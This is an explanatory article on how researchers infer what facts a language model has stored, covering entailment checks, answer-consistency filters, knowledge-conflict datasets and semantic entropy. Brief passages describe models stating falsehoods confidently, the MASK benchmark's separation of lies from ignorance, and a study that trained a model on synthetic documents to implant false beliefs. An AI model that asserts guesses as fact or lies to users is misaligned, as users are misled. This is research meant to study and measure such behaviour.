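# Entailment checks and answer-consistency filters for finding out what a language model has stored

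## What does it mean for a fact to be stored in a model, and why do researchers filter its answers?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the program predicts its training text well. The weights retain some of the content of that text, which is why a model can name the capital of France without looking it up. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, as opposed to information supplied in the prompt. Nobody can look up a fact in the weights because they have no index, so researchers have to infer what a model has stored, mostly from its answers, which are often unreliable. They therefore screen the answers in two ways. An entailment check tests whether the passage a model writes in support of its answer does support it, and an answer-consistency filter tests whether the model gives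 the same answer a second time. Researchers discard the questions that fail and draw their conclusions from the rest.

Researchers usually test what a model has stored with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without documents or search tools. The term goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which gave models of up to about 11 billion weights only the question, so a right answer had to come from the weights or a lucky guess. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the reply to such a question the memory answer and treats it as the conclusion of what the model has stored, whether true or false.

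A model does not store everything in its training text. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small models whose training text can be searched, and all of them answered far more accurately when the prompt included a passage from that text. The gain was smaller for larger models.

### Why one answer is weak evidence

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

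p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A low temperature piles the probability onto the likeliest tokens, and a high one spreads it towards unlikely ones.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine with the same designation, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Anyone who asked once would probably see "BMW" and conclude that the model lacks the fact. Even with ten attempts, the chance of seeing "Volvo" at least once is only about 11%.

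The odds of 63 to 1 hold at temperature 1. If each answer were a single token, the odds would fall to about 8 to 1 at temperature 2 and rise to about 4,000 to 1 at temperature 0.5, with no change in the weights. So how much samples disagree depends partly on the sampler. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), coding agents running at temperature 2 solved none of their test problems under three rules for cutting off unlikely tokens, and 46–62% under another rule.

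At temperature zero, a model always takes the likeliest token, but *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that this makes its output repeatable only in theory. The Decoder's *thinking machines wants large language models to give consistent answers every time* shows DeepSeek 3.1 answering one query in different ways at temperature zero, and names server load as a cause. The usual explanation is rounding error on parallel hardware. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds this incomplete, because the same matrix multiplication gives identical results when repeated a thousand times on one graphics chip.

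Setting the temperature to zero also has no effect on some models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study that tested models on a graduate economics exam, requested temperature zero on every call, but OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family do not support the parameter. The gateway accepted the request anyway, and those models sampled at their defaults.

Even perfect repeatability would be weak evidence that the model has stored a fact. Gemma gives "BMW" a total probability of 0.761, so each token in the answer must be the most likely one at its step, and at temperature zero Gemma should answer "BMW" every time.

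A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded, which is a known weakness. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly say where Oasis first played but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. A researcher who asked only one of these questions would reach a different conclusion depending on which one it was.

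Fluency can also mislead, because training rewards a plausible continuation. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that when a model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still a confident-looking answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

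Clean training data would not remove such errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that, in an idealised setting, the error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts appearing exactly once in training. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

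The phrasing of an answer also doesn't reliably show whether a model is guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its main referent missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, so a hedge is some evidence of an error, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

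### Stored, producible, repeatable, true

Four properties of a fact are easy to confuse: the weights store it, the model can produce it, the model produces it every time, and it is true. The Volvo bus example helps distinguish them.

A model can store a fact in its weights without producing it. In 1,000 sampled answers to one question, Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses", the answer in the reference data. Gekhman and colleagues then tested the model with a probe, a small classifier they had trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal activity. The probe ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong candidates. Some margins were small (0.080 for "Volvo" against 0.065 for "BMW Group"), and a ranking is indirect evidence that the model stores the fact. But the pattern recurred on 7.2% of their questions across three models, where the probe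 ranked the right answer first even though no correct answer, in any wording, appeared in 1,000 samples.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes experiments that trained a model on new facts one after another. Learning later facts left the model unable to answer any test question about some of the earlier ones. Yet when the training had consisted of repeated statements, a sentence expressing a lost fact kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained from the original training.

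A model can also produce a fact unreliably. The researchers accepted "Volvo" as correct, but the model should give that answer only about 12 times in 1,000 samples. Whether that counts as having the fact depends on the definition. Calderon and colleagues, for instance, count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like its training text, and as known only if the model answers correctly across several phrasings.

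A model can also give the same false answer every time, as Gemma should with "BMW" at temperature zero. The weights may store only a true association between BMW and an engine called B58, which the question accidentally triggers, and no false belief about the bus.

Researchers have shown that a model can store a falsehood by training one to do so. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents built around a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that never mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept to the claim when told to doubt it and through a four-turn debate with another model. Plausible falsehoods mostly passed both kinds of test, while blatant ones, such as an inverse-cube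 law of gravity, held up less well. For a filter's purposes, the plausible falsehoods are part of what the model has stored, and a researcher who kept only correct answers would miss them.

### Entailment and agreement

One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first should accept the second. Suppose a passage reads: "The B58 is a bus that Volvo built for city and intercity routes." A natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier for pairs of texts, would ideally label the pair as follows, depending on the claim that comes with the passage:

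| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo built the B58 bus. | Entailment | Accepting the passage commits the reader to the claim. |
| BMW, not Volvo, built the B58 bus. | Contradiction | The passage and the claim cannot both hold. |
| The B58 bus sold well in Sweden. | Neutral | The passage leaves the matter open. |

Entailment is a relation between texts, and neither text has to be true. Xie and colleagues quote a passage in which ChatGPT names Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, which Otto Preminger produced. The passage still entails the answer "Martin Ransohoff". Xie and colleagues keep wrong answers like this one because, they argue, the model has stored those too. An entailment check can catch a mismatch, where the model gives an answer and then writes a passage that supports a different answer or none.

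On a multiple-choice test, agreement between answers is simpler to check than entailment because each answer is a single letter. With free text, someone has to decide which answers count as the same. "NYC" and "New York City" do, but whether "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" do depends on how exact the question is. An exact string comparison would treat both pairs as disagreements, so many filters compare meanings, often by testing whether each answer entails the other.

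*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* gives the reasoning behind consistency filters, which is that a model has no stable belief about a question if it gives incompatible answers to it in separate samples. Kalai's three birthdays fit this reasoning well, but the bus example fits it badly because the samples vary even though a probe finds the right answer inside the model.

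### The studies that need a filter

Filters matter most when a study needs to know what a model held before the experiment began. The clearest case is work on knowledge conflicts, where text in the prompt contradicts the model's memory answer. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a model whose memory answer for the chief executive of Amazon Web Services is Andy Jassy, while the prompt reports that Matt Garman took the post in June 2024. The experimenter wants to see which name the model gives. Without a filter, a model that had only guessed Jassy and then switched to Garman would count as having given up a belief. Xie and colleagues built their two checks, one for entailment and one for consistency, to guard against this error.

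Faithfulness studies test whether a model's answer follows the documents retrieved by a search step and placed in the prompt. Unless researchers check what the model already knew, they can mistake a correct answer from memory for one based on the documents. They can also remove the memory instead of checking for it. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they rely on supplied evidence. Closed-book questions, which are asked without documents, are then used to confirm that the model has stored little. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, a 3-billion-weight LLaMA model had an accuracy of 40.3% with ordinary training and 3.8% with training on anonymised text.

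A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise, so honesty tests have to distinguish lies from ignorance. Without a filter, a test records a lie whenever a model is wrong or guessing. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) therefore ask a model for the same fact several times without pressuring it to lie, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict.

### Two ways for a filter to fail

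A filter can discard a question even though the model has stored the relevant fact, which is called a false discard. It can also keep an answer that didn't come from a stored fact. Both errors can happen with the bus question. If a filter samples two answers from Gemma at temperature 1 and requires them to match, both will be "BMW" in about 58% of runs and "Volvo" in about one run in 7,000.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues ran a filter of this kind on the 4,326 factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the filter kept the first answer. The shares of wrong answers below are the plain accuracy minus the published score that deducts a point for each error.

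| Model | Right, no filter | Right, filtered | Wrong, no filter | Wrong, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The filter removed most of the wrong answers for three of the four models, but it also removed 3 to 13 percentage points of right ones. These figures don't measure the rates of the two errors, because some of the right answers it removed were presumably lucky guesses, which a filter should remove. Some of the wrong answers it kept may also be falsehoods that the model has stored, which researchers studying knowledge conflicts would want to keep.

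A stricter filter accepts fewer random answers but rejects more facts that the model has stored. A model that answers "yes" or "no" at random will give the same answer on both of two attempts half the time, but on all of ten attempts only about once in 500. A fact that the model produces nine times in ten passes the two-attempt test 81% of the time and the ten-attempt test 35% of the time.

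## How does the original procedure combine an entailment check with an answer check?

Xie and colleagues built their procedure to prepare questions for experiments on knowledge conflicts. For each question, it produces a memory answer and a passage in which the model supports that answer, along with a contradicting answer and a passage written to support it, called the counter-memory. The procedure keeps a question if each passage entails its answer and the model repeats its memory answer after reading its own passage.

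The questions come from two datasets. PopQA has 14,267 short questions about people, places and works, generated from the Wikidata database with fixed templates. Each question has a popularity score, the monthly Wikipedia page views of its subject. StrategyQA has 2,290 true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar.

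Xie and colleagues tested eight models, including the March 2023 releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the open-weight Vicuna-33B. The percentages below describe those models, which are now outdated, but other researchers still reuse the data and the reasoning behind it.

### From a question to two opposed passages

Xie and colleagues first prompt the model to answer a question in one paragraph and give its reason or evidence in a second. They tried ten wordings of this prompt and kept the one that gave the most stable results. In their running example, they ask the model who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is. It answers "Demis Hassabis" and adds a passage about how Hassabis founded and led the company. They treat this passage as the memory itself.

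The answer is wrong, since Hassabis was the chief executive, but the procedure keeps wrong answers. On PopQA, ChatGPT was right 44.6% of the time and wrong 44.4% of the time, so dropping the errors would have removed half of its answers. It would also have left only cases where the memory answer is right and the counter-memory is false, which test whether the model can be misled. When a PopQA memory answer is wrong, the procedure uses the true answer as the contradicting one, which tests whether the model accepts a correction. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the data to ten languages and also kept wrong answers, as biased memories that the model has stored.

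That justification assumes that an answer produced by the model's weights was stored in them, which the procedure still has to establish. The weights produce guesses as well as memories, and a wrong answer could be either. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai all came from its weights, but presumably none of them was stored there as a fact.

Next, the procedure drops questions on which the model abstains. The number dropped depends on how readily the model abstains. ChatGPT replied "unknown" to 11.0% of PopQA questions and GPT-4 to only 0.5%, yet GPT-4 answered 48.7% wrong. Some of those wrong answers were probably guesses where a model that abstains more readily would have replied "unknown".

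The researchers then construct the contradicting answer. For PopQA, they replace the name in the memory answer with another of the same type, so that "Demis Hassabis" becomes "Jeff Dean". For StrategyQA, they change true to false or false to true. ChatGPT then writes a passage supporting the new answer, and it may invent evidence as long as the evidence looks realistic. Earlier studies had usually swapped names inside an existing passage. This can produce a passage that calls London the capital of the USA but still lists the Washington Monument among its landmarks. Xie and colleagues suspected that models resisted such passages because the passages were incoherent, so they had ChatGPT write new ones from scratch.

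### The two checks

The support check uses DeBERTa-V2, an NLI model from Microsoft. The model takes a passage and an answer, and the question is kept only if the label is entailment rather than neutral or contradiction. A passage can't entail the single word "True", so for StrategyQA ChatGPT first rewrites each true-or-false answer as a full sentence. Xie and colleagues compared the model's labels with human judgements on 200 random cases and found 99% of the labels correct.

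The own-passage check gives the model under test its own passage as information and asks the question again, to be answered "according to the given information and your knowledge". If the new answer differs from the memory answer, the researchers discard the question. They reason that a passage expressing what a model really believes should lead it back to the same answer. In their view, a model that changes its answer does not trust what it wrote and probably made some of it up.

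The model's passage reaches the own-passage check only after DeBERTa-V2 has found that it entails the memory answer. A model that read the passage carefully should therefore give the memory answer even if it had nothing stored about the subject. Filters based on repeat sampling don't give the model this help. *ParamMute* (2025), for example, describes asking each question five times and counting how often the most frequent answer appears.

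### How many questions each step removes

The table shows how many questions remained after each step for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each percentage is the share of the previous line's questions that the step removed, calculated from the counts that Xie and colleagues published.

| Step | ChatGPT, PopQA | GPT-4, PopQA | ChatGPT, StrategyQA | GPT-4, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 14,267 | 14,267 | 2,290 | 2,290 |
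| Drop abstentions and unusable replies | 12,435 (−13%) | 14,194 (−0.5%) | 2,148 (−6%) | 2,116 (−8%) |
| Support check on the model's passage | 9,359 (−25%) | 11,776 (−17%) | 1,698 (−21%) | 2,015 (−5%) |
| Own-passage check | 8,920 (−5%) | 11,437 (−3%) | 1,627 (−4%) | 1,963 (−3%) |
| Support check on the counter-memory | about 7,950 (−11%) | 9,544 (−17%) | 1,246 (−23%) | 1,356 (−31%) |

For ChatGPT, the support check removed 3,076 PopQA questions, while the own-passage check, which is meant to identify real beliefs, removed only 439.

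The share of questions that the support check removed varied widely between models. On StrategyQA, it removed about 65% of PaLM 2's remaining questions and 5% of GPT-4's, even though both models were tested with the same questions and classifier. Such a wide gap probably reflects how the models write explanations as well as what they have stored, since a terse or indirect explanation can fail to entail an answer the model has stored.

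The last step checks whether ChatGPT's counter-memory entails the contradicting answer, so it tests ChatGPT's writing and not the tested model's knowledge. For Vicuna-33B on PopQA, this step alone removed about half of the remaining questions. On StrategyQA, it removed 607 of the 934 questions that GPT-4 lost in the whole procedure. The experiment needs this step because a counter-memory that doesn't support its answer creates no proper conflict. But the final number of questions is a flawed measure of how much a model knows, or how reliably it knows it, because it also depends on how well ChatGPT writes counter-memories.

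Some of the published figures also disagree. Xie and colleagues separately report how often each model changed its answer in the own-passage check, and these rates don't always match the ones implied by the counts, as they should.

| Model and dataset | Reported rate of changed answers | Rate implied by the counts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, PopQA | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4, PopQA | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| PaLM 2, PopQA | 8.4% | 12.6% |
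| PaLM 2, StrategyQA | 2.7% | 24.2% |

The discrepancy in the last row is the serious one. A different denominator doesn't explain it, because PaLM 2's losses on StrategyQA would still be about 8% of all the questions that entered the support check. The cause is unclear, so PaLM 2's figures deserve less weight than ChatGPT's. The argument below relies on ChatGPT's PopQA figures, which agree.

About two thirds of the PopQA answers that ChatGPT changed went from wrong to right, as did about a third of those that GPT-4 changed. Xie and colleagues discard these along with the other changed answers, which makes sense for their purpose because the counter-memory has to contradict a single memory answer.

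### What the filtered questions showed about conflicts

For the conflict experiments, Xie and colleagues switched to multiple choice. The model picks the memory answer, the contradicting answer or "uncertain". They summarise the choices in a memorization ratio,

M_R = f_m / (f_m + f_c),

where f_m is how often the model picks the memory answer and f_c how often it picks the contradicting one. The ratio leaves out "uncertain" replies. A model that always kept to its memory answer would score 100%, and one that always followed the counter-memory would score 0%.

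When a counter-memory was the only evidence, the models nearly always followed it, provided it was coherent. When given text made by the older method of swapping names, they mostly kept to their memory answers. This helps explain a disagreement in the literature. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which models ignored a name-swapped document about 47% of the time, with Xie and colleagues' finding that models update their answers about 96% of the time. Both studies gave the model one source and differed mainly in the quality of the text.

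When the model saw its own passage and a counter-memory together, it kept its memory answer more often, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias. The bias was stronger for popular subjects, and GPT-4's memorization ratio reached 80% on the most popular questions. GPT-4 also tended to keep its memory answer when two passages opposed it and one supported it.

The label fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT. Adding a passage supporting an answer should make any reader more likely to give that answer, so the rise from the single-passage experiment is not in itself a bias. A reader with no prior view, given one passage on each side, would presumably choose each answer about half the time. ChatGPT chose the memory answer on 42.7% of PopQA questions and the contradicting one on 56.7%, a memorization ratio of 43%. On StrategyQA it chose the two about equally often, at 33.2% and 33.1%.

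ChatGPT's choices also depended on how the evidence was presented. On StrategyQA, it picked the contradicting answer 25.0% of the time when its own passage came first and 41.0% when the counter-memory came first. When the researchers split the evidence ChatGPT had relied on into separate facts, it switched to the intact opposing passage in 38.2% of cases.

A later experiment shows that agreement with memory cannot fully explain why models choose one passage over another. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) gave models one passage written by a language model and one retrieved from Wikipedia, each supporting a different answer. The models strongly preferred the generated passage, even on questions where their closed-book answer matched neither passage. On a set of such questions where the retrieved passage was right, GPT-3.5 gave the generated passage's answer 67.8% of the time and the retrieved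 passage's answer 12.9% of the time. To explain the preference, the researchers point to the generated passages' closer match to the question's wording and to the way retrieval cuts articles off mid-thought.

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, language models wrote the passages on both sides, so the result doesn't apply directly. But ChatGPT wrote every counter-memory, so GPT-4 was choosing between its own passages and a weaker model's. GPT-4's apparent preference for its memory may partly be a preference for better or more familiar writing.

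### Does the same answer show a firm belief?

The own-passage check assumes that if a model holds a belief, reading its own account of that belief should lead it to give the same answer again. If so, a changed answer is evidence that the model doesn't hold the belief. But a repeated answer is evidence that it does only if models without the belief would often change their answers, and there is good reason to think they would not.

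Passing the own-passage check is little evidence that a model holds its answer firmly, in the sense that it would keep the answer when other text contradicts it. ChatGPT passed the check on 95.3% of the PopQA questions that reached it. When Xie and colleagues gave it only two counter-memories on questions that had survived the whole filter, its memorization ratio was 3.7%. This means that when it chose between its memory answer and the contradicting one, it took the contradicting one 96.3% of the time. It followed text that opposed its memory answer about as reliably as it had followed its own passage.

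This comparison is a calculation from separate tables in the paper, and the two figures come from different question formats. The own-passage check lets the model answer in its own words, while the conflict experiments offer fixed options. Within the multiple-choice format, ChatGPT followed the evidence in 99.8% of its choices when it was given two passages that agreed with its memory, and in 96.3% when the evidence didn't match its memory. The difference was only about 3.5 percentage points.

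The check also removed too few answers to raise the proportion of firm ones by much. If half of ChatGPT's 9,359 answers were firm before the check, and it removed none of those, 52.5% of the remaining 8,920 would be firm. In general, a check that passes a share p of the questions can multiply the proportion of firm answers by at most 1/p, which is 1.05 for ChatGPT. On this definition, the 3.7% rules out the possibility that nearly all the answers were firm already, so most of those that were not firm must have passed the check.

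ChatGPT may sometimes have followed a counter-memory because it recognised it as correct, since the counter-memory was correct where the model's memory answer was wrong. But newer models also give up correct answers. Zhao and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and showed it contrary evidence in the same language. On average across ten languages, six models kept the right answer only 13.4% of the time on PopQA and 28.4% of the time on StrategyQA.

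A better control would give a model its own passage when that passage supports an answer other than its closed-book one. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* comes close to this. On 457 of the questions described above, GPT-3.5 had written the generated passage itself, and it returned to its closed-book answer only 0.9% of the time, although it was also given a retrieved passage. If a model follows its own passage even when the passage contradicts its closed-book answer, its agreement with a passage that supports that answer is a very weak test.

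Recent models do the same when given a single contradicting sentence. Jeripity Venkata took 450 PopQA questions and placed one false statement before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the statement 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. For four of the five models tested, the popularity of the subject made little difference. They followed the statement on 97–100% of the most obscure third of questions and on 94–99% of the most popular third. Popular facts presumably appeared far more often in training, so a test that gives both groups almost the same score is a poor way to tell strong memories from weak ones.

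The difference between popular and obscure facts appeared when the conversation already contained the model's own answer and a "new source" then disagreed with it. Claude followed the source 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%, but all five models kept their own answers more often on popular facts. Llama 4 Maverick followed the source on 84.6% of the most obscure questions and 53.8% of the most popular. A filter meant to select firm memory answers could use a disagreeing source like this instead of the model's own passage.

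The model may still have stored the fact even if it doesn't hold to it firmly, since a model can follow a passage because the prompt seems to call for it. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, with the same false statement still in the prompt, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, down from nearly 100%. The own-passage check mentions both the given information and the model's knowledge, so it's unclear which of them the answer came from.

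*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can have an answer stored and still not stick to it. The study tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on Xie and colleagues' data. Because the memory answers recorded in that data date from GPT-4's time and may not match those of newer models, the study kept only questions that every model repeatedly answered correctly without help. This is much better evidence of storage than the own-passage check. The models still adopted the false answer in most cases when a passage supported it, except on the FaithEval dataset, whose passages make openly absurd claims. Only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict.

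Xie and colleagues have better evidence for their interpretation than the own-passage check provides. In another experiment, they gave ChatGPT its own passage and a counter-memory for each PopQA question, then shortened one of the two to just the answer.

| Evidence shown to ChatGPT | Chose memory answer | Chose contradicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both passages in full | 42.7% | 56.7% |
| Memory passage cut to its bare answer | 43.9% | 54.9% |
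| Counter-memory cut to its bare answer | 79.9% | 18.8% |

Cutting the memory passage to a bare answer made almost no difference to how often ChatGPT chose it, while cutting the counter-memory the same way reduced its uptake by two thirds. If ChatGPT had nothing stored on these questions, it should choose a bare answer over a full passage about equally often on either side. Instead, it chose the bare memory answer 43.9% of the time and the bare contradicting answer 18.8%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model needs no explanation for the memory answer because the supporting information is already in its weights.

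This asymmetry is real and hard to explain without some stored content. But it is an average over thousands of questions, and a mixture of well-stored facts and guesses could produce it as easily as uniformly moderate beliefs could. It was also measured only on questions that had passed the filter. Testing whether the own-passage check contributed anything would require running the same experiment on the 439 questions that ChatGPT failed and seeing whether the asymmetry shrinks.

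## How does an entailment test reach its verdict, and where does it go wrong?

Researchers use NLI models for the support check in Xie and colleagues' procedure and for the equivalence check, which tests whether two sampled answers mean the same thing. The same kind of classifier can do well on the support check and badly on the equivalence check, partly because of what entailment requires and partly because of the texts it was trained on.

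### From two texts to a verdict

An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis, in that order, and computes a score for each of the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. It turns these scores into probabilities with the same formula a language model uses for tokens, at temperature 1. For example, scores of 3, 1 and −1 become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

The researcher still needs a rule for turning the label probabilities into a verdict. One option is to choose the most likely label. Another is to accept entailment only if its probability exceeds a threshold. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) set this threshold at 0.5 in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*. If entailment has a probability of 0.45 and the other two labels have 0.35 and 0.20, the first rule returns entailment and the second doesn't.

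A support check runs the test once, from the passage to the answer. An equivalence check runs it in both directions and accepts the pair only if each text entails the other. Consider two answers to the question of who wrote *On the Origin of Species*:

- Charles Darwin wrote it.
- Charles Darwin wrote it and published it in 1859.

Suppose two answers name the same author, but only the second adds a date. The second entails the first, but the first doesn't entail the second, so a strict equivalence check should reject the pair. Some of the trouble with equivalence checks would therefore remain even if the classifier never made a mistake, because mutual entailment is a stricter relation than giving the same answer to a question.

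### Semantic entropy

The equivalence check is the central step in semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*. The method samples several answers to a question, groups the ones that entail each other and computes

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the probability that belongs to group c. In the original version, p(c) adds up the probabilities that the language model gave to the answers in the group, scaled so that all the groups sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 paper in *Nature* also has a simpler version, which uses the fraction of answers in each group and so works when a company hides its model's probabilities. H is 0 when every answer falls into one group, even if they are all wrong, and reaches its maximum when every answer is in a group of its own.

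To form the groups, a program usually goes through the answers in order, adding each one to an existing group if it matches and otherwise opening a new group. Answer A may match B, and B may match C, while A and C don't match. Chejarla (2026) points out in *Anchor and Check* that the groups, and therefore the entropy, can then change with the order of the samples.

Suppose a model answers the Darwin question ten times. Seven answers name Darwin, two name Alfred Wallace and one names Thomas Huxley. With natural logarithms,

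H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80.

Now suppose three of the seven Darwin answers also give the date, and the equivalence check puts those three in a separate group. The model still answers Darwin seven times, but the entropy rises to 1.28 and no group has a majority any more.

| What the equivalence check does | Group sizes | Entropy | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups every answer by author | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | Darwin, 7 of 10 |
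| Separates Darwin answers with a date | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | Darwin, 4 of 10 |
| Separates all seven Darwin answers | 2 and eight of 1 | 2.16 | Wallace, 2 of 10 |
| Merges Wallace with Darwin | 9, 1 | 0.33 | Darwin and Wallace, 9 of 10 |

Splitting a group that holds a share p of the answers raises the entropy by p times the entropy of the split, which here is 0.7 × 0.68, or 0.48. The same mistake therefore adds the most entropy to the questions a model answers most consistently, since those have the largest groups to split. A filter that required a majority would discard the question in the second row, which would be a false discard if the model has stored Darwin's authorship. In the third row, a filter that took the largest group as the memory answer would record Wallace. The last row shows the opposite error, a wrong merge, which makes the answers look more stable than they are.

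### Equivalent answers that fail

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) measured how much wordiness matters in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They took 20 sampled answers to each of a set of search-engine questions and paired the shortest correct answer with the longest, which gave them 1,000 pairs. All the pairs should count as equivalent, but the average entailment probability over both directions was only 0.291. Typical pairs would presumably score higher, because these differ in length as much as the samples allow.

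Hoche and colleagues blame the low score on the extra detail in the longer answer, which stops the short answer from entailing the long one, but this can't be the whole explanation. If only that direction failed, the long answer would still entail the short one with a probability close to 1, and the average of the two directions would be about 0.5. The average was 0.291, so the two probabilities add up to about 0.58, and the probability that the long answer entails the short one can't have averaged more than that.

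The form of the short answers is probably a second cause. NLI models are trained mostly on complete sentences written by people, whereas the shortest answer to a question is often just a name. In another test on 1,000 pairs, Hoche and colleagues compared full sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris" with bare reference answers such as "Paris". The average score was 0.265, even lower than before, although such sentences only restate the question and the name.

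Adding the question to both texts should help, since it turns an answer like "Paris" into a claim about a capital. But Pishehvar and colleagues found that a template with the labels "Question" and "Answer" lowered entailment probabilities even for nearly identical answers, apparently because the classifier hadn't been trained on text in that format, so they switched the template off. Hoche and colleagues also describe joining the question to each answer, so some of their low scores may have the same cause.

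Invented detail has the same effect as true detail. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra and then added made-up history or statistics. The entropy was at its maximum even though nearly all the samples agreed on the city. They report this case and the template problem as bugs they fixed, without error rates, so neither shows how common the failure is. Two accurate answers can also fail the two-way test because they present the information in a different order. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives an example with two accounts of heating ice.

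These failures can make semantic entropy useless. Hoche and colleagues measured how well it separates right answers from wrong ones by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy with an NLI model averaged 0.610. When they replaced the NLI model with their own comparison method and kept the same sampled answers and entropy formula, the average rose to 0.726. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, it rose from 0.458 to 0.843. They did not limit the length of the answers, which probably made the NLI model's task harder than in a study that asks only for a name.

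### Different answers that pass

An entailment test can also wrongly treat different short answers as equivalent. Chejarla had models answer two sets of factual questions in a few words and used a small NLI model to decide which answers were equivalent given the question. The NLI model merged 9,812 pairs. Chejarla checked a random 200 by hand and judged 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 (8%) clearly wrong. Ten of the 16 were pairs of short proper nouns, such as "bagpuss" and "casper" or "kiwano" and "kiwi". When the answers are one word each, the question makes up most of both texts being compared, and a small classifier may respond to that overlap.

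The 8% figure is rough because one person did the labelling, and with 200 pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%. It is the share of merged pairs that should have stayed apart, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier failed to merge equivalent pairs. Chejarla expects a larger classifier to remove most of the wrong merges.

On these questions, entailment did worse than a simple string comparison that ignores case, punctuation and articles. Using entailment instead lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 0.011 to 0.026. For semantic entropy with five samples, AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.808. Chejarla didn't test how much of the loss came from wrong merges.

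### Why a support check can be accurate

These results seem to conflict with the 99% accuracy that Xie and colleagues found for their support check, but the tasks differ much more than the classifiers do. Xie and colleagues used the largest version of DeBERTa-V2, and Hoche and colleagues used the next size down as their standard NLI model. Both models were trained on the same collection of sentence pairs.

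A support check only needs to test whether a long text entails a short one, which is the easy direction. A passage that gives Darwin's birthplace and education as well as his authorship still entails that he wrote the book, so extra detail does no harm. The texts also suit the classifier, because the passages are ordinary prose and the answers in Xie and colleagues' published examples are mostly full sentences, such as a statement that Antonio Vivaldi composed a certain opera. Most of the pairs were probably clear cases, since a language model wrote each passage specifically to support its answer.

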